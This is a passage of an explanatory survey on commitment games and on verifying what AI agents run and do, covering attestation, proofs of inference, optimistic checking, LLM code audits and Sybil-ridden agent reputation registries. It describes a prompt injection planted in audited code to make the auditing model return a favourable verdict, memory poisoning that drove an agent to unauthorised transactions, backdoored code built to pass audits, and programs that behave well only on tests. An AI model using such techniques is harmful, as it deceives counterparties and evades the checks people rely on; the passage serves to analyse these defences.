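With three players, each simulation would start 1.9 new ones on average, and the process might never end. Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers, so that they stop at the same depth. Simulation can then support any payoffs that the players could reach together and that give each player more than its threat point. They prove that some of the equilibria in Tennenholtz's theorem are unattainable without the shared numbers. The simulated programs must also be unable to detect that they are in a simulation, because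 otherwise they could cooperate there and defect in the real game.

### The commitment folk theorem

Programs are one kind of conditional commitment. In *A commitment folk theorem*, Kalai, Kalai and colleagues (2010) study conditional commitments in general and begin with an example of two that conflict. If two shops each advertise a price of $500 and promise to undercut any competitor by $50, no pair of prices can satisfy both advertisements.

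Commitment devices avoid such contradictions by responding to the other player's device rather than to the action that device chooses. A shop's advertisement must therefore name a definite price for every advertisement the other shop could place.

"A Commitment Folk Theorem" proves that every two-player game with finitely many actions has a set of commitment devices that can support any pair of average payoffs the players could reach by coordinating their actions, as long as neither gets less than its threat point. For each such pair, some equilibrium in the choice of devices gives the players those payoffs.

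One of their games can describe two agents that want the same delivery slot. If both insist on it, each gets 2. If only one insists, it gets 10 and the other gets 0. If both give way, both get 0. By randomising independently, the agents could average at most 3.125 each. Under the theorem, they can average 5 each, because the devices can hold a lottery that neither agent controls. Each agent submits a random number between 0 and 1, and the devices add the two and keep the part after the decimal point. If the result is below 0.5, agent A insists and agent B gives way. Otherwise, they do the reverse. An agent can't improve its chances through its choice of number if the other picks at random. If one agent refuses the lottery, the other agent's device insists, so the agent that refused gets at most 2.

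The theorem assumes that both players know the full range of devices and how each responds to every other, and that each device has access to the one it faces. A player may decline to commit, in which case the other player's device has no access to that player's plans. The theorem also allows a very large number of equilibria. If A's device proposes one lottery and B's another, the agreement fails. Kalai and colleagues think that non-binding talk beforehand would usually be enough for the players to settle on the same lottery.

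### Why silence can be bad news

An agent can also disclose facts about itself. Suppose a supplier's service is equally likely to be worth 2, 4 or 12 to a buyer. The supplier knows the value from an audit, and can show the audit report for free but cannot forge one. The buyer pays what it expects the service to be worth.

- If no supplier showed its report, the buyer would pay the average, 6. A supplier worth 12 does better by showing its report.
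- Silence then means 2 or 4, so the buyer pays a silent supplier 3. A supplier worth 4 does better by showing its report.
- Only a supplier worth 2 is left, so the buyer pays 2 for silence.

Economists call this *unraveling*. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) shows that the same happens with vague claims. If a seller of boxed apples says that a box holds at least six, buyers conclude that it holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said so. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) describes the buyer's attitude as extreme skepticism.

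Grossman's buyers know that the seller knows how many apples are in the box. Without that knowledge, they can't assume that a silent seller is hiding something. If only half of all suppliers have been audited, and the rest don't know their own quality, a silent supplier may have no audit to disclose. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) explains that unraveling fails when buyers are unsure what evidence a seller has and the seller cannot prove that it has none.

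In a typical group of six suppliers, three have no audit and are worth 6 on average, and the other three have audit reports showing values of 2, 4 and 12. If only the best shows its report, the five silent suppliers are worth (18 + 2 + 4)/5 = 4.8 on average. A buyer who cannot tell them apart pays each of them 4.8, so the supplier worth 4 gains by hiding its report. If nine suppliers in ten have had an audit, the buyer pays a silent supplier only 3. A supplier worth 4 then shows its report, but one worth 2 still gains by hiding it. This agrees with a result by Dye (1985) and by Jung and Kwon (1988), which *With a Grain of Salt* (2023) sets out: the more likely a seller is to have information, the worse the news must be for the seller to withhold it.

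It isn't enough for the buyer to know about the audit. Suppose the buyer knows, but the supplier thinks there is only a 50% chance that it does. A supplier worth 4 then stays silent, because it expects an average offer of 4.8. If the buyer doesn't realise that the supplier is unsure, it assumes that a silent supplier is worth 2 and offers 2. If it does realise, it can't tell whether the supplier is worth 2 or 4, so it offers 3. Both sides know that the supplier could have shown a report, but this is not common knowledge, so the buyer can no longer reliably infer the quality from silence.

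Auditors could post a hash of every report next to the supplier's name on a ledger that both sides openly check. The existence of a report can then become common knowledge, within the limits of the ledger, while its contents stay hidden. An audited supplier that says nothing about its report can't then pass for one that was never audited.

Unraveling can fail for other reasons. If showing a report costs 2.5, a supplier worth 4 would keep only 1.5, so it stays silent. A cost of 0.5 would not stop it from disclosing. *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) finds that unraveling can also survive fixed costs when very bad outcomes are common. *Withholding Verifiable Information* (2022) studies buyers with only a few possible actions. For example, a buyer that can only accept or refuse a fixed price of 5 may accept from every silent supplier because their average value is 6, so even the best supplier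 gains nothing by showing its report.

### Revealing only to those who reveal in turn

Evidence can also reveal something its owner needs to hide. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) gives an example in which one country offers another a share of disputed territory. The second country could win a larger share by letting inspectors confirm that its army is strong, but they would also learn which of two places is its weak point. Suppose the first country gains 2 by attacking the right place and loses 3 by attacking the wrong one. Without an inspection it would have to guess, losing 0.5 on average, so it would not attack. After an inspection it would. The second country therefore refuses the inspection. If the first country thinks a strong army is unlikely, it offers too little, and they go to war, which harms both.

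DiGiovanni and Clifton extend commitment devices to cover disclosure. Each agent learns its own private facts and then submits a device. The device reads the other devices and decides which agents will see those facts, as well as what action to take. It can reveal or withhold the facts but not falsify them. In the equilibrium they construct, every device follows these rules:

- Reveal the private facts to each agent that has submitted the agreed device.
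- If all agents have submitted it, take the agreed actions, which may depend on everything revealed.
- If one agent has not, reveal nothing to that agent and punish it.

The second country can now admit the inspectors because the first country's device has ruled out an attack on the weak point. Without the device, the second country would keep the inspectors out, and the first would learn nothing.

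DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that these games can produce any payoffs the agents could reach if they had no private information, as long as each agent, given what it knows about itself, expects at least as much as it would get under punishment. These payoffs include efficient ones, where no agent could gain without another losing. Forges's earlier *A folk theorem for Bayesian games with commitment* (2013) also requires that no agent could gain by lying about its private information, a condition that verified disclosure makes unnecessary.

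The agents must keep their secrets from anyone they punish, because the punishment may work only if its target is uncertain about those secrets. For example, a country that already knew the weak point might do well despite the punishment. The devices in Peters and Szentes (2012) disclose information to everyone, so they can support fewer outcomes.

These devices recognise each other by exact match, like CliqueBot. DiGiovanni and Clifton therefore also give a program that simulates the others to check whether they disclose and cooperate. Sometimes it discloses and cooperates unconditionally, so that the simulations end. This makes it slightly exploitable. If the largest payoff is 10 and the program acts unconditionally with probability 1%, an agent can gain at most about 0.2 by deviating.

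### What the theorems take for granted

These results assume that the program an agent discloses is the one that acts for it. In Tennenholtz's model, one computer compares the files and runs them. If A runs its program on its own machine, it could show B one file and run another, unless B can check, for example through hardware attestation. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if both players can change what their programs do without the other noticing, the only equilibrium outcomes left are those of the original game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both players then defect. In the joint order, the agents could still both reserve or both hold back.

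Testing A's program doesn't fully solve this. If B can only observe how the program behaves on test cases, A can submit a program that behaves well on those and differently on everything else. B's tests are useful only if A's program can't distinguish them from the real order.

The agents also have to understand what they read. DiGiovanni and Clifton doubt that independently trained neural networks will be able to recognise each other's commitments unless their developers coordinate. B might have a complete copy of A's weights and still not know whether they meet B's conditions for disclosure.

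The theorems also assume it is common knowledge which programs are possible and that each program receives the other's true code. Suppose A and B run the matching program on separate machines and send each other their files. If B's file arrives but A's gets lost, A's program finds a match and reserves, but B's does not. Exchanging code this way brings back the problem of lost messages, which the agents could avoid by having one trusted computer, or a smart contract, hold both files and run the comparison once for both.

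Reading an agent's code may also reveal the private facts stored in it before the agent has agreed to disclose them. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest keeping strategy and data in separate modules. Alternatively, the agents could place copies of themselves in a secure box, where the copies inspect each other and report only what the devices allow. If a copy tries to send out anything else, the box deletes its contents.

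### Agents that inspect and then forget

*Conditional Recall* examines what agents could gain if they could prove that they had forgotten something. One use is to address a problem that Kenneth Arrow described in the market for information. Suppose someone offers A a forecast of the supplier's prices. A wants to read the forecast before paying, but has no reason to pay after reading it. With verifiable forgetting, A could put the payment in escrow and let a copy of itself read the forecast inside protected hardware. If the copy decides to buy, the hardware releases the forecast and the seller gets the money. Otherwise, the hardware erases the copy's memory and A gets its money back. A's decision can still leak a little information, because A's principal can infer from a refusal that the forecast didn't seem worth the price.

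An agent can also benefit from forgetting what it has learned about its customers. In another example, a shop meets the same customer on two days. The customer values the product at the same amount on both days, and that amount is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. A shop that remembers whether the customer bought charges 0.3 on the first day, then 0.6 on the second day if the customer bought and 0.3 if not. Customers who value the product at less than 0.6 therefore don't buy on the first day, and the shop earns 0.45 on average. A shop that forgets charges 0.5 on both days and earns 0.5 on average, but the customer's average gain falls from 0.325 to 0.25.

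Forgetting can also weaken threats. A criminal gang that extorts a different business each day may punish low offers so that later victims will fear it. If all the businesses verifiably forget what the gang has done, punishing them no longer builds a reputation, and there is an equilibrium in which the gang accepts low offers. If only one business forgets, it gains nothing, because the gang still wants to frighten the others.

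Software can keep hidden copies, so a promise to forget needs enforcement. *Conditional Recall* relies mainly on protected hardware, and acknowledges that researchers have extracted secrets from such hardware by observing its timing and memory use. The other side must also know that the software forgets. A customer who suspected a shop of keeping a hidden record would still delay buying to get a lower price the next day.

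## Proving which program ran and what it did

A and B can gain from reading each other's programs only if the program A shows is the one that acts for it. B can get evidence of this from a report signed by A's hardware, a cryptographic proof of the computation, a result that anyone may challenge, or a receipt from whoever A dealt with. These kinds of evidence support different claims, and their extra cost ranges from almost nothing to many times the cost of the computation itself.

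### Hardware attestation

Some processors have a protected area, a *trusted execution environment*, that the rest of the machine cannot read or alter. Suppose A runs its purchasing program in one, and B wants to check a decision:

1. B sends a *nonce*, a random number that it has never used before.
2. The processor computes the hash h of A's program as it loads.
3. The program works out its decision y from the input x, and passes a hash of both to the processor.
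4. The processor signs a report containing h, the nonce and the hash from step 3.
5. B uses the manufacturer's certificate to check that the signing key belongs to a genuine processor, and compares h with the hash it expected.

B can then rely on this sentence:

*A program with hash h, running in a protected part of a genuine processor, reported output y for input x after B chose its nonce.*

The processor signs whatever the program passes to it in step 3, so B has to know that program h reports its inputs and outputs correctly. The sentence doesn't cover what else the program does or whether A will still be running it an hour later, and it may not cover the model either. Sokolov (2026), in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*, points out that attesting a particular model requires including its weights in the hardware's measurement, which not all deployments do.

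B also learns very little from a hash until B can connect it to readable source code. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) describes a scheme in which an operator publishes its source code and enters the hash of each release in a public log. Clients review the code, build the program themselves, and accept the hash only if their build produces it and the log contains it. A and B can then see that they are relying on the same program, though both reviews may have missed something malicious.

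Allen and colleagues report that attestation on NVIDIA's hardware adds less than 7% overhead when running a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, and almost none with 70 billion. But B has to trust the manufacturer, the design of a complicated chip and anyone who can physically reach the machine.

### Attacks on the hardware

Manufacturers design these protected areas to withstand hostile software, but not an attacker with tools and physical access to the machine. Intel's original version could detect tampering with the encrypted memory. To support terabytes of memory, Intel dropped this feature from the later server versions and used a simpler encryption that turns identical data into identical ciphertext. TEE.Fail, an attack published in 2025, exploits these repeated patterns by intercepting the traffic between processor and memory.

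Intel describes the trade-off in its account of the server version. noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference* quotes an NVIDIA white paper that lists "Sophisticated Physical attacks" among the threats NVIDIA's protection does not cover. The vendors therefore leave physical security to whoever runs the data centre. Some recent designs add evidence that the processor is registered and housed in a secured building.

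It therefore matters who owns the machine. If A's principal owns it, the party B wants to check has physical access to it. A cloud company with no interest in the order would be a better host.

Other attacks need only software. An older flaw in some Intel processors, ÆPIC Leak, let an attacker extract secrets from running programs and forge attestations. Allen and colleagues add that the technical design cannot rule out a manufacturer secretly helping a spy agency produce valid attestations for a fake protected area.

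### Old reports and erased memories

A report can be genuine but out of date. If nobody checks the nonce, A can run the approved program once, save the report, and present it again after switching to a different program.

*A Challenge-Nonce Freshness Gap in Project Veraison's TPM Reference Schemes* (Sokolov, 2026) reports this weakness in Veraison, an open-source program for checking attestation reports. One of its reference schemes checked the signature and the machine's measured state but not the nonce. The scheme copied the nonce into its results, which hid the omission. When Sokolov submitted a valid report from one session in another, Veraison accepted it.

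The fix was a one-line change that exposed the report's nonce and a rule that compared it with the current session's nonce. Veraison then accepted the report in its original session and rejected the replay. Sokolov ran the tests on a software imitation of a security chip, but the fault was in the checking program. A second scheme for the same type of chip had the same gap in its source code, while three schemes for other hardware checked the nonce.

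A nonce chosen by one agent does not prove to another that a report is fresh. Suppose A and B both want to check the supplier's program. A chooses a nonce and gets a fresh report, but B cannot tell whether A chose the nonce today or last week. They could instead use the hash of a recent ledger block as the nonce. Nobody could have predicted that hash, so both agents can tell that the report is newer than the block.

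The operator of a machine can also interrupt a program and restore an earlier copy of its state, which erases everything the program has recorded since that copy was made. If A's program had recorded a promise to B in that time, the restored program would have the same hash but no record of the promise. Allen and colleagues describe defences in which a group of machines, or a blockchain, tracks the latest state. They also cite research showing that the connection to the blockchain is often flawed, and that a correct connection may slow the program considerably.

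### Proofs of inference

*Inference* means running a trained model on an input. People who use a model over the internet normally can't tell which model answered. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) gives the example of a routing service that secretly substitutes another model to save money. With a proof of inference, users do not have to trust the service or a chip maker:

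1. The provider publishes a cryptographic commitment to the model's weights.
2. The user sends a prompt x and contributes to a random seed r, which determines the model's random choices.
3. The provider returns the output y with a proof that the committed weights, x and r lead to y.
4. The user checks the proof against the commitment, without seeing the weights.

The certified sentence is:

*The function F, with the weights fixed by commitment c, gives output y on input x with random seed r.*

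Until recently, such proofs took far too long for everyday use. *DiFR* (2025) cites 2,646 seconds for each *token* (a word or part of a word) from a model with 7 billion parameters. As late as August 2026, Allen and colleagues considered proofs for the largest models several orders of magnitude too computationally demanding. Anthropic's FlashProve and the system Solberg presents in *Sable* (2026), both from November 2026, are much faster. *Sable* also compares the two.

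| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters in the model | 400.7 billion, of which each token uses 16.15 billion | 32 billion |
| Speed on one graphics processor | About 111 tokens per second | 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds, or about 44 per second |
| Time compared with ordinary inference | 70–95 times | 41–50 times |
| Size of proof | About 18.8 MB | 134.8 MiB for 4,096 tokens |
| Hides the weights | Yes | No |

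The figure of 70–95 times comes from Pogorelec (2026), *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*. According to Solberg, a Sable proof for 4,096 tokens costs 6.4 cents. FlashProve gets its speed from handling 24 stretches of 1,024 tokens at once, so a full batch takes nearly four minutes.

The two systems also prove different things. By default, a FlashProve proof checks one token, the most probable next token after a given text. An optional setting checks every token of a stored reply against a looser standard. FlashProve does not check random choices, and a reply that someone has cut short still passes. If A's model wrote "Reserve, provided the supplier has confirmed", A could show B a valid proof for just "Reserve".

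A Sable proof covers the whole reply, including the random choices and where the model stopped. But each proof reveals a little about the computation, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 of them would expose secret weights. Sable therefore suits models whose weights are already public.

With either system, A can obtain a proof that its model chose to reserve, but A can still hold back. The proof covers only the computation and does not bind A to act on the result.

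*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) offers a weaker but much faster check. The provider commits to every intermediate value in the network, and the client then picks an output at random and follows a path back to the input, checking the arithmetic at each step. In a comparison test, an older proof system needed 388 seconds for a 7-billion-parameter model, while the provider's commitment took 5.8 milliseconds and the client's check about 12. The check catches a provider that ran a model with noticeably different behaviour, because the intermediate values differ too, but it may miss one that invents the values to deceive the client.

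### Why rounding makes re-execution difficult

Anyone with the weights could check A's output by running the model again, if two honest runs always gave the same output. Random choices are easy to handle because the second run can reuse the first one's seed, but rounding is harder.

Models normally use *floating-point* numbers, which keep a limited number of significant digits. Suppose a computer keeps three and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts from the left, 1,000 + 4 = 1,004 rounds to 1,000, and adding the other 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, 1,000 + 8 = 1,008 rounds to 1,010. Two computers that add the same numbers in different orders can therefore get different results without either making a mistake.

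A graphics processor adds thousands of numbers in parallel, in an order that can depend on the hardware, the software and how many requests it is handling together. Changing the order can slightly change the result because of rounding. If two tokens are almost equally probable, that small difference can change which one the model picks, and every later token may then change as well. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* notes that commercial services give varying answers to the same prompt even at the setting that always picks the most probable token.

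One remedy is to fix the order of every addition, as a system called Verde does, so that different machines get identical results. Sable replaces floating-point numbers with whole numbers, which loses some accuracy. When Solberg compared the whole-number version of the 32-billion-parameter model with the original, their top-ranked next tokens matched at only 86.3% of positions. For two newer models, scores on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics stayed within 1.7 percentage points of the originals'. B should therefore make sure that A acts on the output of the whole-number version, since a proof about that version is little evidence of what the original would have produced.

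A system called TAO keeps ordinary floating-point numbers and accepts any result within a tolerance, which it sets from the mathematics of rounding and from measurements on different hardware. But if A's model assigns almost equal probability to "reserve" and "hold back", either answer might fall within the tolerance, and A could pick the one it preferred.

### Letting a result stand unless someone objects

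*Optimistic checking* avoids proofs unless there is a dispute. Allen and colleagues describe the usual procedure, which a smart contract oversees:

1. A puts down a deposit and posts its claim that program h gives y on input x.
2. Until a deadline, anyone else with a deposit can post a different result.
3. If someone does, both sides commit to a record of every state their computation passed through, and the contract asks each for the state at the halfway point.
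4. If the two states match, the sides must diverge in the second half. If not, they diverge in the first. The contract repeats the question for that half until one operation is left.
5. The contract carries out that operation itself and penalises whoever got it wrong.

A trillion operations need only about 40 rounds, because each round halves the number in dispute. If nobody objects, the certified sentence is:

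*A claimed that program h gives y on input x, and nobody successfully challenged the claim before the deadline.*

This is good evidence for y only if someone was able and willing to check. A challenger needs the input and the weights, which rules out most secret models. Checking also takes about as much computation as the original run, so, as in *The Fragility of Commitment*, a challenger that is sure of A's honesty has no reason to check.

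A and B can draw a shared conclusion from the lack of a challenge, as the muddy children do when nobody steps forward, but only if it is common knowledge between them that somebody competent is checking. The contract might help by paying a named checker to post its own result every time, though A could bribe the checker.

Blockchains already use optimistic checking for large numbers of simple transactions. Language models are harder to check this way because the usual method updates a commitment at every memory write, and a model makes an enormous number of them. Newer designs narrow the dispute to a larger unit. Verde's referees may have to multiply large matrices, which is too much work for most smart contracts. TAO narrows the dispute to a single operation of the network, then settles it with rounding limits or a committee that reruns the operation. Allen and colleagues leave open which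 design would add the least overhead to ordinary inference.

The waiting time may matter more to A and B. If challengers have a day to respond, B cannot safely rely on a result posted this morning for an order that closes this afternoon.

### Receipts from the other side

The methods so far are about computation. B may care more about what A did, such as whether it sent the supplier a reservation. According to noze, logs are the kind of proof that companies can actually show an auditor today. If A signs its own log, the certified sentence is:

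*The holder of key k signed a record stating that it sent request x and received response y.*

The software that acted also wrote the record, so an operator could swap in a cheaper model or switch off a safety filter and still produce a validly signed log. Sokolov proposes including a hash of the recorded outcome in an attestation report. Substituting a different outcome later would then invalidate the report. But nobody can re-run the model to confirm that it would produce that outcome unless someone also records the state of the random number generator and fixes the order of the arithmetic.

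Figuera (2026), in *Notarized Agents*, has the service that receives the agent's request sign the record instead. In his protocol, Sello, it works like this:

1. A carries a signed access token that contains its principal's public encryption key.
2. A presents the token when it sends the supplier a request.
3. The supplier writes a receipt with the time, the result, and hashes of the request and response. It encrypts the receipt for A's principal and signs it.
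4. The supplier publishes the receipt in an append-only log that independent witnesses also sign.
5. The principal finds the receipt by the token's hash, checks the signature and decrypts the contents.

The principal can now rely on this sentence:

*Service s states that someone using token t sent it a request with hash x, and that it returned a response with hash y.*

A cannot forge such a receipt because it does not have the supplier's signing key. If someone steals that key, backdating a receipt to before the theft will not help them, because Sello uses the time when the log recorded the receipt.

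Signing and publishing a receipt takes little computing, but the supplier must be willing to do it, and Figuera concedes that services currently have no reason to. A supplier that colludes with A's operator can issue a false receipt. If A never contacts a service, there is no receipt, so the principal cannot tell an idle agent from one that used services outside the system.

Receipts could help with A's deposit contract, which cannot detect whether A reserved. If the supplier signed a receipt that the contract could read, no oracle would have to fetch and vouch for a web page. The receipt would have to be unencrypted, unlike Sello's. The contract would still depend on the supplier's honesty, and the receipt would come too late for B, which has to decide without seeing A's choice.

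### Audits of secret code

If A's purchasing program is a trade secret, the methods above leave three gaps, according to Allen and colleagues. First, attestation can show B that the program with hash h is running, but B has never seen the code and so learns nothing about its properties. Second, a zero-knowledge proof could show that a hidden file has some property, but not that the agent now answering B is running that file. Third, the properties B cares about, such as having no known security flaws or obeying a data-handling policy, are too open-ended to express in a form that a proof system can check.

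Attestation could close the gap between the file and the running agent if the proof named the file's hash. It would not make the properties any easier to define. For that, Allen and colleagues turn to a language model, which can assess code against a loosely worded standard. The audit runs inside protected hardware:

1. A sends its code, encrypted, to an auditing program with a known hash g.
2. A language model in that program inspects the code and gives a verdict v.
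3. The processor signs a report containing g, h and v, and the code never leaves the protected area.
4. When B deals with A, it asks for a fresh attestation and checks that the running program also has hash h.

B then has an attestation that program h is running, together with this sentence:

*Auditing program g examined the code with hash h and reached verdict v.*

Both agents in a deal can check the same report, so its verdict can become common knowledge between them, but it may still be wrong. Allen and colleagues treat the reliability of these audits as an open question, especially for code written to pass the audit while hiding a backdoor.

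*Agentic Witnessing* (2026) describes an auditor of this kind and an obvious attack on it, in which the code under audit contains a comment telling the model to ignore its instructions and return a favourable answer. The system fixes the hash of all the files before the audit starts and signs a transcript, so A has to plant the comment in advance and leaves a trace of it. The trace helps an investigator afterwards, but B may already have relied on the verdict.

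If the auditor uses a publicly available model, A can also test variants of its code in private and submit only one that passes. If each variant has an independent 2% chance of wrongly passing, 50 attempts give A a 64% chance of finding one that does. The auditor's error rate on ordinary code is therefore a poor guide to its error rate on code selected this way. Keeping the auditor's model secret would make such testing harder, but B would then have to trust an auditor it could not inspect.

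### Known weights, unknown behaviour

B can know all of a model's weights and still not know what an agent using them will do. *AI Identity* (2026) observes that protected hardware faithfully executes whatever code it receives. A language model is code that can behave very differently depending on its input text.

Some of that text comes from the operator. A's principal could add the instruction "hold back if a rival offers more than 1" without changing the model's weights. Song (2026) notes in *FlashProve-Next* that customers of closed models cannot check the hidden prompt, the numerical precision or how much reasoning the provider paid for. Song's system aims to prove individual replies without revealing hidden prompts or reasoning, so B would still not learn what A's prompt asked for. One demonstration, on a model with only 0.6 billion parameters, took 450 seconds.

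The agent also receives text through tools, such as searches and the supplier's website, and from its memory. Allen and colleagues describe experiments on ElizaOS, a framework for agents that manage cryptocurrency, in which researchers corrupted small parts of an agent's memory and caused it to make unauthorised transactions. Protected hardware can restrict an agent to authenticated sources, but a genuine page from a social network may still contain an attacker's post.

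B's knowledge goes out of date when A's operator installs a new version. The new version's hash won't match the audited one, so B has to start again or refuse to deal. But if the prompt and settings are in a separate file that the hash does not cover, the operator can change them without causing a mismatch, so B should find out what the hash includes.

If B had the weights, the seed and every input, and could reproduce the arithmetic, it could run A's model and see the decision in advance. Usually some of the inputs do not exist until A makes its decision, so B may be certain of what program h would do on any input it tries and still not know which input A will receive.

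A could make itself easier to predict by taking this decision away from the model. Its attested program might contain a short fixed rule that sends the reservation once the supplier's undertaking is final on the ledger. The model could handle the negotiations but could not stop that message. B would then need to understand only the rule and the code that protects it. A's operator could still prevent the message by switching off the machine.

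## Who stands behind a key: identity, reputation and control

When A's message reaches B, its signature shows that someone used A's private key. B may still not know which agent used the key, or whether a person did. B may also need to know whether the same party holds many other keys, whether anyone else controls this one, and who can overrule the agent.

### A public register of agents

ERC-8004 is a draft Ethereum standard for finding AI agents and deciding whether to trust them. De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis (2025), in *ERC-8004*, propose three registries, which run as smart contracts:

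- The *identity registry* gives each agent a number and a link to a registration file, which contains its name, a description and the addresses where others can reach it.
- The *reputation registry* stores reviews from the agent's clients.
- The *validation registry* stores the results of independent checks, such as re-running the agent's work, a cryptographic proof or hardware attestation.

An agent's entry is a token that its owner can sell. The owner can also change the file or appoint operators to manage it. An early draft on Ethereum's site warns that the registry can link a file to an entry but cannot guarantee that the advertised abilities work or are harmless. OneKey (2026) describes an optional feature that lets an operator show that it controls the website it advertises, which would help B connect an entry to a company it already knows.

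The registration file has no required field for the agent's model. In the *ERC-8004* discussion thread, a developer called this a big gap, because agents can behave very differently depending on the model. The reply was that services for which the model matters should verify it through re-execution or attestation, and that others can rely on reputation. Owners can mention a model in the description, but they can switch models without updating the file.

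Reputation is a poor substitute if the agent changes. Another participant in the *ERC-8004* thread objected that good ratings don't guarantee the same results after the agent is sold. Reviews refer to the entry's number, so the buyer gets the old reviews along with the token. The ledger records the sale, so B could check for one and ignore any earlier reviews.

For now, most users have only reputation to rely on. The identity and reputation registries went live on Ethereum on 29 January 2026, and a few days later on two other blockchains, BNB Smart Chain and Base. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that none of the three had a validation registry on its main network by 13 May. Polygon and 0G Labs (2026) also list identity and reputation registries on their main networks. peaq lists all three registries on its test network, where developers try out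 software before using it for real.

### What the registries contain

Xiong and colleagues collected every entry and review on the three blockchains up to 13 May 2026, along with the files they linked to.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file that declares a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Agents with reviews | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
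| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Scored reviews that came from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Reviewed agents left with no valid reviews after removing these | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

Most entries were placeholders. On Ethereum, 53% had no link to a file. The paper's abstract describes the services in the second row as live, but the count includes any agent whose file lists a service, whether or not it works, so the share of working agents may be even lower. Many descriptions were also copies. Of the 98,702 agents with a usable description, 49,187 had the same sentence about a "multi-chain trading agent".

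The number of accounts doesn't reliably show how many parties control them. On Ethereum, the top 1% of accounts owned 58.5% of the agents. But some large accounts belong to platforms that register agents for other people. An account associated with one platform, Nookplot, received 6,975 entries on Base and transferred 6,909 of them to different accounts. Those accounts might belong to thousands of users, or a single user might control them all.

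### Fake identities

Creating a key costs nothing, so one party can pose as many parties. This is called a *Sybil attack*. The reputation registry stops an agent's owner and operators from reviewing the agent, but it only checks their account addresses. An owner can create a new account, send it a little money for fees and post a review from there.

In the early draft, an agent had to sign an authorisation for each reviewer, and scores had to be between 0 and 100. The version that Xiong and colleagues studied has neither rule. The authorisation rule would not have stopped owners from approving their own fake customers. Reviewers can now give almost any number as a score, and the registry's summary function takes a plain average. The most-reviewed agent had 1,552 reviews averaging 99.9, and a single review of about −155,000 would have reduced its average to zero. The median fee for posting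 a review was 5.5 cents on Ethereum and about a quarter of a cent on Base.

A new account needs money for fees, so Xiong and colleagues looked for coordinated reviewers by tracing each reviewer's funding. They identified the account that first funded each reviewer, then the account that first funded that one, and so on. They treated reviewers as a coordinated group if their funding led back to the same account, on one blockchain or across all three.

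This method could group strangers together. Many people get their first cryptocurrency from an exchange, which may pay thousands of customers from one account. Xiong and colleagues excluded smart contracts as funders but do not mention excluding exchanges. They also do not estimate how many reviewers they flagged wrongly.

Their payment data are another reason for caution. On Base, 770 reviews cited a proof of payment, and 92.6% of these came from flagged reviewers, the same share as for reviews with no evidence. Xiong and colleagues conclude that such proofs mean little, because the registry doesn't check them. But 669 of the reviews cited a payment number that matched a real payment on the ledger. Only 57 of the 770 came from unflagged reviewers, so at least 612 of the reviews that cited real payments came from flagged ones. A reviewer could have copied someone else's payment number or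 paid itself, but some of these flagged reviewers may have been real customers.

The method can also miss coordination. An attacker could fund each account from a different source, or through a smart contract. Xiong and colleagues found one operator on Base that used a contract to fund 80 accounts. Each account gave ten agents a score of 100, and 79 of the accounts then did nothing more.

Patterns like this make it unlikely that most of the reviews were independent. On BNB Smart Chain, one group of 20 accounts wrote 21,863 reviews, about three-quarters of the total, and 73% of the group's reviews gave a score of 70. The reviews may still have been honest, since a monitoring service might also use several accounts. Flagged reviewers also didn't always raise an agent's score. Among agents that had other reviews too, removing those from flagged reviewers lowered the median agent's score by 11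 points on Ethereum but raised it by 9 on BNB Smart Chain.

Whatever the exact number of fakes, B has good reason not to rely on the reviews. At least 98.7% of reviews on each blockchain came with no evidence that the reviewer had ever dealt with the agent. On Base, at most 6.2% of reviewers had ever made a payment through x402, a payment system for agents that the standard's designers expected reviewers to cite. Some reviewers may be customers who paid in other ways or used free services, but B can't tell which reviewers those are.

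### When everyone can see a misleading record

Suppose the supplier has twelve reviews. Ten, from accounts with the same original funder, give it 100. The other two, from unrelated accounts, give it 40 and 50. If A and B are both known to check the registry, they can have common knowledge, within the limits of the ledger, that twelve accounts posted these scores. But the supplier may have written the ten high reviews itself, so A and B can't conclude that it has ten satisfied customers.

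If both agents believe the reviews, the effect is like that of a false public announcement, and both may reserve when they should not.

A and B may also draw different conclusions from the same reviews. The average is about 91 with all twelve reviews and 45 without the group of ten. The registry's summary function requires the caller to choose which reviewers to include, so there is no official score. Even if A has worked out that the supplier is unreliable, it can't be sure that B has. The agents could solve this by agreeing on a formula beforehand, though the formula can still give a misleading score.

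If it is common knowledge that reviews are easy to fake, both agents may ignore them. An honest supplier then gains nothing from its real reviews.

### Making reviews harder to fake

Xiong and colleagues make six recommendations for the standard:

- Define one test for whether an agent is active, and hide agents that fail it.
- Give each type of score a fixed unit and range.
- Replace the plain average with a median or similar measure, and limit how much one reviewer can contribute. (One reviewer on Base had posted 1,181 reviews of the same agent.)
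- Require each review to refer to a payment or task that others can verify.
- Make influence expensive, for example with a deposit that the reviewer loses after a successful dispute.
- Limit the influence of each principal, by grouping accounts that share a funder or an attested identity.

They have not tested these changes. A median would stop one extreme review from deciding the score, but someone who can create accounts for a few cents could still outvote the real customers. A supplier could meet a payment requirement by paying itself through a second account, losing only the fees. Grouping accounts by funder would stop careless attackers, but others would learn to fund their accounts separately, and customers who funded their accounts from the same exchange might have to share one vote.

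An attested identity would be harder to fake, but someone would have to check who each reviewer was, and A and B would both have to trust the checker. A follow-up proposal, Ethereum's *ERC-8126*, describes how outside providers could verify registered agents.

### Knowing a key is not the same as controlling it

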